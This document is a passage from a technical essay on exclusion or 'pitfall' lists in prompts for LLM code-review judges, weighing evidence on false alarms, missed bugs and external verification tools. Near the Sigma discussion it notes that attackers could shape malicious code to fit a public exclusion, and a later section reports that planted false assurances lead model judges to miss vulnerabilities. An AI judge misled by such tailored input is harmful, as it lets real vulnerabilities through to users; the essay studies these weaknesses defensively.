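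The kernel prompts also keep some of this material in a separate file, `false-positive-guide.md`, according to NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a guide for network developers. Other files describe individual parts of the kernel, and the judge loads them only when relevant.

The facts in a pitfall list can be wrong or become outdated. In *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026), who maintains the guides for two parts of the kernel, reports that one claim in them was wrong from the start and another was right until the code changed. Tabba proposes that every claim cite the specification or the source code, that every rule include a real patch whose correct verdict is known, and that a named person be responsible for each guide. Anyone can then use the patch to retest the guide after an edit. No automatic check yet shows that a model with correct facts still reaches the right verdict.

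Google's Pigweed project, which makes software for small devices, puts some facts in the code instead of the prompt. If a reviewer wrongly warns that a program might divide by zero, the developer adds a check that the divisor isn't zero just above the division, with a comment that refers to the false report. The next reviewer will see the check, and so will anyone who later changes the division, so it is less likely to go out of date than a line in a prompt. This works only for facts about particular code, so general facts such as Java's default values still belong in the prompt.

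The model and the tool need to be recorded along with the list's wording. The talk *Yelled at by LLMs* compares six combinations of model and tool on one set of DPDK patches, and lists between zero and about five false positives per combination. Claude Opus 4.7 in a web browser found one major bug and raised no false alarms, while Claude on the command line found no bugs and raised one mild false alarm. One set of patches can't rank the tools, but it does show that a result from one may not carry over to another.

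A useful record for each exclusion would contain:

- its wording, scope and exceptions
- the source of any fact it states
- a program that attracted the false complaint, and a similar one with a real bug
- both error rates with and without the entry
- the model, the tool and the date of the test
- the person responsible for it

### Which lists have a measured effect

Most of these prompts document what people do in practice, and none comes with a test that compares results with and without the pitfall list while keeping everything else the same.

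| Prompt | Published result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security review | None in the prompt file | None |
| DPDK's AGENTS.md | A reason for the August change, but no error rates | None |
| Cloudflare's reviewers | About 1.2 findings per review | None |
| Linux kernel prompts | About half of 300 known bugs found, with about 50% false positives | None |
| *Reasoning Jury* | Score of 83.9 | 85.3 with a simpler prompt |

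Cloudflare makes the strongest claim, that its "What NOT to Flag" lists are a big part of why its system doesn't average ten or more findings of doubtful quality per review. Its first attempt, a plain request to find bugs, produced invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The later system produced 159,103 findings in 131,246 reviews over a month, about 1.2 per review. But it also uses specialised reviewers and a coordinator that discards findings it classifies as false, reading the source code in uncertain cases. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the remaining findings were true. Engineers overrode the reviewer on only 0.6% of changes, which is weak evidence of accuracy because most findings don't block anything.

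The introduction to kernel-patches' *Kernel patch review prompts* gives results from two tests of an early version, covering both missed bugs and false reports. On 300 changes known to have introduced bugs, the judge found about half of the bugs. On new changes, it reported a bug in about 10%, and about half of those reports seem to have been false. If so, it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the new changes, but half of its reports were still wrong because most changes contain no such bug. These figures describe the whole set of prompts, and there is no run without the prompts for comparison.

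*Reasoning Jury* compares two prompts, and the more elaborate one, which contains the specificity tests, did slightly worse. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 with it and 85.3 with the simpler one. The score combines the share of faulty steps that the judge found with the share of sound steps that it did not flag. The gap may be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 200 solutions, and the prompts differ in many ways besides the tests. Wang and colleagues kept their own, more elaborate prompt because it also produces severity ratings and more detailed comments, though the score doesn't measure whether those comments are true.

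Better evidence comes from two studies that changed one part of a procedure at a time. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms and found more real bugs when it rechecked its answers against a list of rules. The recheck also gave the model a second look at its answers, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. When Elasky and colleagues cut four blocks of instructions from their contest judges' prompt, one judge improved and another got worse, so a list that works with one model needs to be retested with each new one.

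## What exclusions cost

An exclusion is worth keeping only if the false complaints it prevents would do more harm than the real bugs it hides. The case for a pitfall list rests on four premises:

- A judge's false complaints recur in a few categories.
- The judge can recognise when an exclusion applies.
- Excluding those complaints leaves its true findings intact.
- The list stays valid for new code and new models.

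False complaints do recur. The evidence is mixed on whether judges apply exclusions correctly, and it mostly counts against the other two premises.

### Recurring complaints

Four of the twelve categories in Jin and Chen's count cover 87% of the false rejections. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a security auditor for the tools that AI agents use. Exclusion conditions take up a substantial part of each detection rule because the auditor's main failure is reporting too much.

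Recurring false complaints in a category aren't enough to justify excluding it. A prompt writer also needs to know what share of all the complaints in that category are false, which Jin and Chen's counts don't show because they cover only false rejections.

### Whether the judge follows the exclusion

A judge can make the forbidden complaint anyway, or it can apply the exclusion to a real bug.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested a simple prohibition on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer but banned the obvious word, much like asking for the capital of France without using "Paris". The model used the banned word in 5% of its answers when its chance of choosing that word without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%. In 27% of the failures, the ban made the word more likely.

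Exclusions target complaints that a judge already tends to make, so they may be least reliable for the complaints a team most needs to prevent. The parallel with Rana's model isn't close, though, because that model had to answer with some word, while a judge can leave a complaint out.

Prohibitions had mixed results in a study of models that write code. In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025) had three models extend a library that solves partial differential equations, and added a rule to the prompt when an error recurred.

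| Recurring error | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a complicated function, `einsum` | Do not use it | Worked |
| Import of a library that wasn't installed, `jmp` | Do not import it | Worked |
| Import of a class that doesn't exist, `PeriodicBC` | You cannot import it | Failed |
| Use of the variable `omega` before defining it | It must be provided | Failed |
| Wrong type of value for `omega` | It must be a float | Failed |

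Renaming `omega` to `freq_val` fixed both errors with that variable. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models either took `omega` for a global variable or had rarely seen it written out in similar code during training. For `PeriodicBC`, they added an empty class with that name to the library, so the import no longer failed.

This is weak evidence about judges. The models were writing code, they date from 2024 and early 2025, and the paper doesn't count how often each rule failed. The two rules about `omega` were also requirements, not prohibitions. But changing what the model reads when a rule doesn't work may also help with judges. That could mean giving every variable a unique name in the copy of the code the judge receives, or adding a check to the code, as Pigweed does.

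Models can also follow rules less reliably when the list is long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which 20 models had to follow between 10 and 500 rules about including keywords. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a point and then fell more sharply. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) estimated that GPT-4o mini carries out rules correctly only half the time when given about 36 of them, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni when given about 34.

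Those numbers don't give a maximum length for a pitfall list. A list of 50 exclusions may contain only one or two that matter for a given program, which should make it easier to follow. But a good exclusion has conditions and exceptions, and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists conditional rules among the types its benchmarks leave out.

An average compliance rate is also a poor guide to how often a judge follows any one entry. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked coding agents against individual instructions in project files and found that agents followed most instructions either almost always or almost never. A list that a judge follows 80% of the time may therefore consist of many entries that nearly always work and a few that hardly ever do.

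### When an exclusion only seems to apply

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a bug in an Android audio driver that both an LLM filter and human reviewers had overlooked. In simplified form:

```c
int items[16];
/* value: a 64-bit number that the user controls */
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = value;              /* keeps only the lowest 32 bits */
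for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = next_item();
```

If `n` is −4,294,967,279, it passes the check because it is less than 16, but its lowest 32 bits are 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end of the array, even though the check appears to limit `n` to at most 16.

Suppose a pitfall list says, "Do not report a write past the end of an array if the code checks the limit first." This rule would seem to apply to code that compares the index with the limit, even if the check fails to prevent the write. To discover that the rule doesn't apply, the judge has to work out the types and possible values of both variables, which takes about as much analysis as finding the bug.

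This difficulty affects most exclusions that dismiss a bug as impossible. Disproving a bug takes more work than confirming one, as with uninitialised variables, but an exclusion makes it easy for the judge to conclude that there is no bug.

### Real bugs in the excluded categories

Code written by models sometimes contains uninitialised variables, which a prompt writer may be tempted to put on an exclusion list. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small tasks taken from real changes to C projects such as FFmpeg. The Clang static analyser reported four uninitialised variables in GPT-4o's code, four in the human programmers' code and none in the code from the other two models, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder. They are rare, at about two per 100 changes for GPT-4o, and some of Clang's reports may be false.

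The best measurement of what a published exclusion list hides comes from a test of Claude Code's security review. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, collected 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications and wrote a working attack for each. The prompt's rules exclude or restrict three kinds of flaw that appear among them:

- **Open redirect:** a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to an attacker's site.
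- **Prototype pollution:** an attacker changes properties that many JavaScript objects share.
- **Regular-expression denial of service:** a crafted piece of text makes a search pattern run for an extremely long time.

The prompt excludes the last kind and allows reports of the other two only at extremely high confidence. Tal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with this prompt and with a general audit prompt. The second run covered 19 of the 20 applications, so the table compares only those.

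| Vulnerabilities | Found with Claude Code's prompt | Found with the audit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open redirect (11) | 5 | 9 |
| Prototype pollution (6) | 4 | 5 |
| Regular-expression denial of service (3) | 0 | 2 |
| All three kinds (20) | 9 | 16 |
| Other kinds (78) | 69 | 71 |

(The last row leaves out cross-site scripting in React and Angular applications, which the prompt treats separately.)

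The model could find most of these flaws but reported fewer of them under the restrictive prompt. Its reporting of other kinds barely changed, which makes it less likely that the audit prompt was simply better overall. However, the two prompts differ in many ways, each ran only once, and the runs were about a month apart. All the authors work for Snyk, which sells a competing analyser. The test also can't show how many false alarms the policy prevented, because it only measures whether known vulnerabilities were found.

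Letting a model discard reports after the search also removes true ones. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), models rechecked their own vulnerability reports. GPT-5.6 Sol's recheck kept about 98% of the real vulnerabilities, but of the nine reports it dropped, six were true and only three were false.

The losses were much larger when Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to filter 200 warnings about kernel drivers, 40 of which were about confirmed bugs. Different versions of the filter discarded 11 to 18 of those 40. They still scored 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher in accuracy than a more cautious system that discarded none of the 40, because false alarms outnumbered bugs four to one. In an industrial test described in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, the best filter was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall stayed below the 90% the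 company expected.

### The break-even condition

As before, an exclusion lowers the false-rejection rate *r* by Δ*r* and raises the false-approval rate *a* by Δ*a*, and a share *p* of programs is faulty. If a false rejection costs *R* and a false approval costs *A*, the rule for keeping an entry can be rearranged as:

*A* / *R* < [Δ*r*(1 − *p*)] / [Δ*a* *p*]

An exclusion prevents some number of false rejections for each extra bug it leads the judge to approve. A team should keep the exclusion if one missed bug does less harm than that many false rejections.

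In a hypothetical example, an LLM judge reviews 1,000 changes to a C project. Of these, 20 contain an uninitialised variable, close to the rate Clang reported for GPT-4o. The judge catches 18 of the 20 and falsely reports an uninitialised variable in 49 of the other 980. The 18 and 49 are invented figures. The judge's verdict on each change depends only on whether it reports this error.

| Exclusion | False rejections prevented | Extra bugs approved | Break-even cost ratio |
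|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the whole topic | 49 | 18 | 2.7 |
| The same ban, where compiler warnings catch 15 of the 18 | 49 | 3 | 16 |
| Entry with a scope and exceptions | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Few teams would accept the ban on its own, since it leads to one missed bug for every 2.7 false alarms it prevents, and a missed bug usually does more harm than that many false alarms. When a compiler is also used, the same wording lets far fewer bugs go undetected per false alarm prevented. The narrower entry lets through fewer still by that measure, though it prevents fewer false alarms overall.

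The same reasoning applies to the restrictions in Claude Code's security prompt. If they caused all seven of the extra misses, and one missed vulnerability does as much harm as 20 false alarms, they would have to prevent 140 false alarms across the 19 applications to offset the misses, or about seven in each.

Mistaken labels can greatly change the measured trade-off between false rejections and false approvals. Farrag's prompts illustrate this even though they contain no exclusions, because dropping the request for an explanation and a fix also makes judges reject less often. On the audited labels, the shorter prompt lowered false rejections by 5.4 percentage points and raised false approvals by about 0.3 points. If 10% of programs are faulty, it prevents about 162 false rejections for each extra faulty program approved.

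But 79 of the supposedly correct programs were defective, and the shorter prompt made judges miss more of them. When those programs are counted as faulty, the shorter prompt lowers false rejections by only 2.2 points and raises false approvals by roughly 2.5. The ratio drops from 162 to about 8. A team that tests an exclusion against a weak test suite can likewise credit the exclusion with preventing false complaints when the complaints were true.

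The harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. A developer may dismiss it in a minute, but an automated system may change working code. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised 1,080 answers that had to meet requirements a program could check, such as a word limit. When given reports from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that its answers had already met. When told only to revise, with no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56.

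### Becoming more accurate or just reporting less

A fall in the number of false complaints doesn't show that a judge has improved, since deleting reports at random also lowers it. The judge in the earlier example, whose error rates are both 10%, checks 1,000 programs, of which 50 are faulty. It rejects 95 correct programs and 45 faulty ones. If someone deletes a fifth of its rejections at random, 76 correct programs and 36 faulty ones are still rejected. The false-rejection rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the share of rejections that are wrong stays at 68%, and nine more faulty programs are accepted.

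An exclusion beats random deletion only if it removes a larger share of the false rejections than of the true ones:

Δ*r* / *r* > Δ*a* / (1 − *a*)

In Tal and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code's prompt missed 7 of the 16 vulnerabilities (44%) that the audit prompt found in the restricted categories. To do better than random deletion, it would have to remove more than 44% of the false complaints in those categories. Even an exclusion that does better than random deletion can fail the break-even test.

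A harder test for an exclusion list is to compare it with a stricter reporting threshold. Most judges can report less without a list, for instance by dropping their least confident complaints. A fair comparison would adjust the threshold of the judge without a list until it makes as many complaints as the judge with one, then count the real bugs each finds.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained GPT-4-family models to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors hid bugs in some of the code and rated the critiques. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

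The team built a control for this. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of:

predicted quality + *λ* × number of passages criticised

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more of the serious problems but also make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues varied *λ* to plot this tradeoff as a curve, but they didn't know which point on it was best for the people using the critiques.

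Their results include both kinds of change. Without this selection step, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The team thought this was partly because the critic was more cautious, making fewer false claims but missing more bugs. But compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, it made fewer false claims and missed fewer bugs, as a more accurate judge would. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

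Fewer false complaints may not improve the final result either. In a smaller run of the revision experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer satisfied every requirement instead of whether it was good. The judge then wrongly flagged 40.5% of the requirements that the answers had met, down from 55.3%, and the model revised 228 answers instead of 275. But revision raised the share of requirements met by 5.5 percentage points with the new question and 6.5 with the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

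Another of their experiments, in which the judge looked for errors in answers based on source passages, suggests why. The whole gain in errors found came from showing the judge the passages, while stating the requirements removed the most false complaints. Kumar and colleagues conclude that what a judge detects depends on its evidence, and what it reports depends on its instructions. They drew this conclusion after their planned prediction had failed, and none of these experiments involved code. If it holds for code, a pitfall list will mostly change which suspected errors the judge reports, unless the list contains facts the judge lacked.

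In the same study, numbering the sentences of the source and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

### New wording, new code and new models

Any edit to a prompt can change verdicts, regardless of its content. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each wording to measure how often a judge's verdict changed when the prompt stayed the same. Rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did on all four tasks, and most of all for ratings from one to five. None of the tasks involved code, but an exclusion's apparent benefit could likewise come from the change in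 wording rather than from what it tells the judge to exclude.

A prompt writer who tries many exclusions will also find some that seem to work by luck. If 20 useless entries each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Mahmud's best trio of judges lost its advantage when it was chosen on one part of the benchmark and tested on the rest. An exclusion list written and tested on the same reviewed programs could similarly fail on new ones.

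The incoming code changes too. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a judge gradually agrees less with people because the cases it receives change, even though the model and prompt stay the same. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the prompt could restore the lost performance, though how well this worked depended on the model, the revision method and the timing. The list therefore needs regular maintenance.

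A new judge model can make an exclusion list unnecessary or harmful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of research proposals, using the same prompts. Only one of the three newer versions seemed stricter, and that result was uncertain. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless for ranking them.

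On 48 pieces of code review, the newer Mistral model could still tell good from bad but was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. Exclusions written to restrain the older model could make such a judge approve too much.

Teams may keep such exclusions anyway. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that alert security staff to suspicious log entries. Maintainers add an exception to a rule when it raises too many false alarms. They added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exception when its rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack.

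These are conventional rules, not prompts, but the incentives are similar. People add an exception when noise appears, but to remove it they need to know why it was added and whether that reason still holds. Attackers can also exploit exceptions. Of the Sigma exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64% would cover any program given the right filename. Someone who knows a public pitfall list might similarly write malicious code to fit one of its exclusions.

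### How to test one exclusion

To isolate the effect of one exclusion, a team has to run the same judge with and without it, on programs with and without the defect it concerns. For an exclusion that forbids reporting variables as uninitialised when `sscanf` has filled them, the programs could come in sets of three.

The clean program, which attracts the false complaint, is the earlier example that adds `a` and `b` only if `sscanf` returns 2. Its faulty twin differs in one condition:

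```c
int a, b;
if (sscanf(text, "%d.%d", &a, &b) >= 1)
    return a + b;
```

If the text is "5", `sscanf` fills only `a` and returns 1, so the program reads `b` uninitialised. The third program has an unrelated bug, to test whether the entry makes the judge miss other bugs. Some of the twins should come from real projects, because judges in Mahmud's study missed real bugs more often than automatically generated ones. Someone should also confirm every label by running the program or reading it closely.

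Each program then goes to the judge under four conditions, in random order and with the same version of the model:

1. the existing prompt
2. the existing prompt again, to measure how often verdicts change by themselves
3. the prompt with the new entry
4. the prompt with a placebo, an entry of the same length about something that none of the programs contain

The placebo matters because irrelevant text can change an LLM judge's output. In Zhang and Yang's study, adding irrelevant facts changed the gap between the two Qwen versions by 0.33 standard deviations, while adding relevant facts changed it by 0.04.

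The team should record both the verdict and every complaint, and count only changes larger than those from repetition and the placebo.

| Clean programs | Faulty twins | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rejections | As many bugs found | The entry works |
| Fewer rejections | Fewer bugs found, in about the same proportion | The judge merely reports less |
| Fewer of the banned complaints, but as many rejections | As many bugs found | The judge gives a different reason for the same verdict |
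| No change | Fewer bugs found | The entry only does harm |

If the entry causes no extra misses among 150 independent twins, the 3/*n* upper limit on the true increase is about 2 percentage points. With 30 independent twins, it is about 10. The team can use that limit as Δ*a* in the break-even condition to check whether the entry would still be worth keeping.

The same programs can be reused when the model changes. Zhang and Yang propose checking each new judge on a fixed set of examples before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls to the model.

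## Checking the judge's claims outside the prompt

An exclusion stops a judge from reporting an error whether or not the error is real. The alternative is to let the judge report it, then check the claim before anyone acts on it. This works only if the claim is specific. A tool can check "line 5 reads `total` before anything assigns it", but "logic error" is too vague to check.

### Three tools for uninitialised variables

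The Java compiler's check on local variables follows a rule called definite assignment: every path to a line that reads the variable must assign it first. The rule mostly ignores whether a path can really occur, so the compiler rejects this harmless code:

```java
int x;
if (n > 0) x = 1;
if (n > 0) System.out.println(x);
```

The two conditions are identical, so the program would never print an unassigned `x`. The rule sometimes rejects safe code like this but never accepts code that could read an unassigned variable, so if the code compiles, the complaint is false.

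C does not require compilers to reject a program that might read a variable before it has a value. Compilers offer optional warnings, but these miss many cases. For example, when a program passes a variable's address to a function defined elsewhere, the compiler generally assumes that the function sets the variable.

A static analyser can follow a value from one function or file to another. Large programs have too many paths to examine exactly, so analysers approximate. Some treat impossible paths as possible and raise false alarms, while others skip paths and miss bugs. A *sound* analyser never skips a possible execution, so if it finds no errors in the code it was given, that code has no errors of the kind it looks for.

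A run-time memory checker, such as MemorySanitizer or Valgrind, records which parts of memory a program has written as it runs. It reports an error when a decision depends on memory that the program hasn't written. It can't detect errors on paths that the run didn't take.

The table applies the tools to the earlier C examples, with compiler warnings switched on.

| Code | Compiler | Static analyser | Run-time checker |
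|---|---|---|---|
| `sum`, never given a starting value | Can warn | Can report the bug | Reports it once the total affects a decision |
| `a` and `b`, read if `sscanf` returns 2 (correct) | Usually silent | False alarm possible unless it knows what the return value means | Silent on every input |
| `a` and `b`, read if `sscanf` returns 1 or more (faulty) | Usually silent | Needs the same knowledge to find the bug | Reports it only for text such as "5" |
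| `level`, set by `read_level` (faulty) | Usually silent | Can report the bug if it has the function's code | Reports it only if the sensor is off |

A judge's complaint about C code can still be true even if the compiler gives no warning or the program runs without errors under a memory checker. A run-time report of the error is strong evidence that the complaint is true, while a sound analyser finding no such error is strong evidence that it is false.

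A judge can help others check its claim by supplying an input that triggers the bug. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs meant to trigger reported flaws. A validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so one that passed was strong evidence of a real flaw. Failing to produce a valid program proves little, since the model may not have found the right input.

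### Turning an explanation into facts

Another approach is to check the judge's argument. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tested this on 20 uninitialised-value bugs that a memory checker had found in Google's internal projects. The model received the record of the function calls that led to the error, and had to explain the cause. The method then has four steps:

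1. The model collects any code that its explanation relies on but doesn't show.
2. It rewrites the explanation as a trace, a sequence of code lines that shows how the value moves.
3. It translates the trace into facts, using a fixed vocabulary.
4. A conventional logic program tests whether the facts satisfy a rule.

In one bug, a program set aside memory for audio data without filling it, and an encoder in another file later read it. The central facts, in shortened form, were:

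```
uninitialized(data_, audio_buffer.cc, line 375)
flow(data_, line 375  ->  buffer, stream_encoder.c, line 2538)
uses(buffer, stream_encoder.c, line 2538)
```

The rule requires some *x* and *y* such that *x* is uninitialised at one place, its value flows to *y* at another, and the program uses *y* there. These three facts satisfy it. Without the `flow` fact, the explanation would include a cause and an effect but no link between them, and the logic program would return "don't know".

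The model explained each bug five times, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logic program confirmed only 18 of the 88, mostly because the model left out facts that its own explanation contained. Extracting the facts five times and combining them raised the number confirmed to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program confirmed 27 after one extraction. The program confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations.

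The method has a serious gap for non-existent errors. Sistla and colleagues tested only whether the facts in an explanation support its conclusion, and left checking that the facts are true to future work. To support the false complaint that `total` is uninitialised in `mean_positive`, a judge could state that `total` is uninitialised on line 2, that its value flows to line 5 and that line 5 uses it. The rule would accept this argument, although line 2 sets `total` to 0. All 20 bugs in the test were real, so the results can't show how often this would happen.

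The method also checked answers about whether two versions of a program behave the same. It caught six of the model's eight wrong answers. In one of the six, the versions differed only in the order of two loop conditions:

- `str[i] != 0 && i < len`
- `i < len && str[i] != 0`

The first version reads `str[i]` before checking that `i` is within the text, so it can read past the end. The model called the versions equivalent, but the logic program found that the read depended on different conditions in each. The program missed two wrong answers. The model had made those errors because it hadn't fetched all the relevant code, which also left the program's facts incomplete. The program also raised false alarms on three correct answers, including one about replacing a `switch` statement with an equivalent `if`.

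### Letting an analyser decide

EVIDENT, Li and colleagues' system for checking Android driver warnings, dismisses a warning only if a sound analyser examines the code and rules out the error. Analysing a whole kernel this precisely is impractical, so a language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the necessary objects and calls the relevant part of the driver.

The analyser can miss a bug if the harness restricts the inputs too much. In the audio driver described earlier, the bug occurs when the user supplies a large negative number. A model might reasonably limit the input to between 0 and 16, and the analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the driver has one. EVIDENT therefore makes the model let every numeric input take any value its type allows. It also checks that the harness reaches the reported line without bypassing earlier steps.

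The next table shows the results of giving GPT-5.5 different amounts of control over 200 warnings, of which 160 were false and 40 were about real bugs.

| Input values | Harness checked | Final decision | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | No | Analyser | 116 | 9 |
| Full range | No | Analyser | 99 | 1 |
| Full range | Yes | Model, after seeing the analyser's result | 98 | 4 |
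| Full range | Yes | Analyser | 102 | 0 |

For comparison, a coding agent with the same model and free access to the source dismissed 124 false alarms and 18 real bugs. When told to prioritise not missing bugs, it dismissed 123 false alarms and 11 real bugs. The instruction was worth adding, but most of the wrong dismissals remained.

EVIDENT's caution left 58 false alarms for people to inspect. In 22 of these, the analyser wasn't precise enough to use safeguards that were in the code. Each warning cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, but with a sample that small, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

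These warnings came from conventional analysers, which report where a value starts and how it reaches the faulty line. A judge's complaint could go through the same process if it included that path, as the third draft exclusion on uninitialised variables requires.

### Hints about one program

A tool can also run before the judge and put its findings in the prompt. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, did this at IBM for judges of COBOL, an old language that many businesses still depend on. They generated 100 faulty programs, and experts studied what two judges missed. The judges often overlooked omissions, such as a missing check that a file operation had succeeded.

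The team then wrote a checker that recognises more than 30 types of error by matching patterns in the code. For each match, it adds a short message, called an analytic hint, to the judge's prompt. On 100 new faulty programs, four judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors without hints and 48% to 74% with them, depending on the judge and the wording. The best result came from gpt-oss-120b with detailed instructions to address each hint.

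These percentages overstate how well the method works. Nobody knew how many errors the programs contained, so the team counted everything that either the checker or the unaided judge had reported. Many of the counted errors were therefore already in the hints, and a judge could score by repeating them. The count left out errors that both had missed and could include ones that the unaided judge had invented. All the programs were faulty, so the test couldn't measure false rejections. The paper describes the explanations as richer and more accurate with hints but gives no scores for them.

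With hints, the judges also named only about 45% to 70% of the issues they had named without them. Fandina and colleagues suspect that the hints drew the judges' attention away from other issues. Some of the missing issues may have been invented, or may have disappeared because judges vary between runs. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

A hint describes something a tool found in the program being judged, while an exclusion applies to every program the judge sees. With the exclusion "Do not report variables that an earlier line assigns", the judge still has to work out whether the rule applies. The hint "Line 2 assigns 0 to `total` before the loop" gives it the answer for one variable, and the hint disappears when someone deletes line 2 and reruns the tool. IBM's hints point out errors, but a hint like this one could prevent a false complaint.

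### When the hint is wrong

Reassuring hints are also the most dangerous kind. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from an analyser, some deliberately false. The functions came in pairs, a vulnerable version and its repaired version. A false assurance was a note that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there.

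DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the drop was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and the DeepSeek model cleared more repaired functions when given false alarms (79%) than when given true notes (67%).

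Judging by the models' answers, this is probably because a note that a check is missing makes the model look for it, and often find it, while a note that the check exists gives the model a reason not to look. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances by the same automatic count. An exclusion such as "memory errors are impossible in Rust" is also an assurance, so judges may accept it just as readily, though Liu and Gao didn't test exclusions.

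Warning the model in the prompt didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then list the refuted notes as contradicted in the judge's prompt. In a test planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For Qwen Plus, the rise from 78% to 84% could be chance.

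Correct hints about the whole function improved accuracy by only about two points, so a team that adds correct hints should expect a modest benefit at best. The team should also check any hint that could cause the judge to drop a complaint.

### Sorting alerts into real and false

A judge's complaints resemble a static analyser's alerts, and there is more evidence on how to separate real alerts from false ones. Klieber and colleagues ran each model several times on the same alert and checked whether its verdicts agreed. On one of three test collections, they also had the model compare the reasoning from its different runs before choosing a verdict. With these steps, o4-mini and two gpt-oss models flagged at least 98% of real bugs for repair or human attention and dismissed at least 94.8% of false alarms.

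Part of that success may come from memory. When the researchers disguised the programs in one well-known collection, o4-mini could often still identify the test cases. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a different collection, whose labels they made themselves and did not publish.

A consistency check also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as GPT-5.4's unanimous errors on Mahmud's circuits.

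Alerts from ordinary company software are harder. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* used 433 alerts from Tencent's advertising software, 328 false and 105 real. The alerts concerned null pointers, reads or writes outside an array, and division by zero. The four models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now old.

| Method | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs kept |
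|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Best combination with static analysis | 94–98% | 75–88% |

The better method replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. Conventional analysis extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the reported line, and the model checks whether they can all be true at once.

Across all methods and models, checking an alert took 2 to 110 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12, while a developer needs 10 to 20 minutes. With Claude Opus 4, the best method would leave about 112 of the 433 alerts for people to read, at a total cost of about $52. That would save developers roughly 50 to 110 hours, but it would also dismiss about 13 of the 105 real bugs.

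A model can also save time without dismissing any alerts. According to the same study, its explanations cut the time a person needs to check each one from about ten minutes to three.

### What went wrong in practice

Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that checks outside the prompt can fail too. The report draws on several months of running automatic prompt improvement, in which one model rewrites another's instructions and the system keeps changes that raise the score. Most of the work was on legal and commercial documents, with one set of tests on code quality.

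The judge could see a fault and still misjudge it. One code library contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for quality and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had described the code correctly, so checking its quotations would not have caught the mistake.

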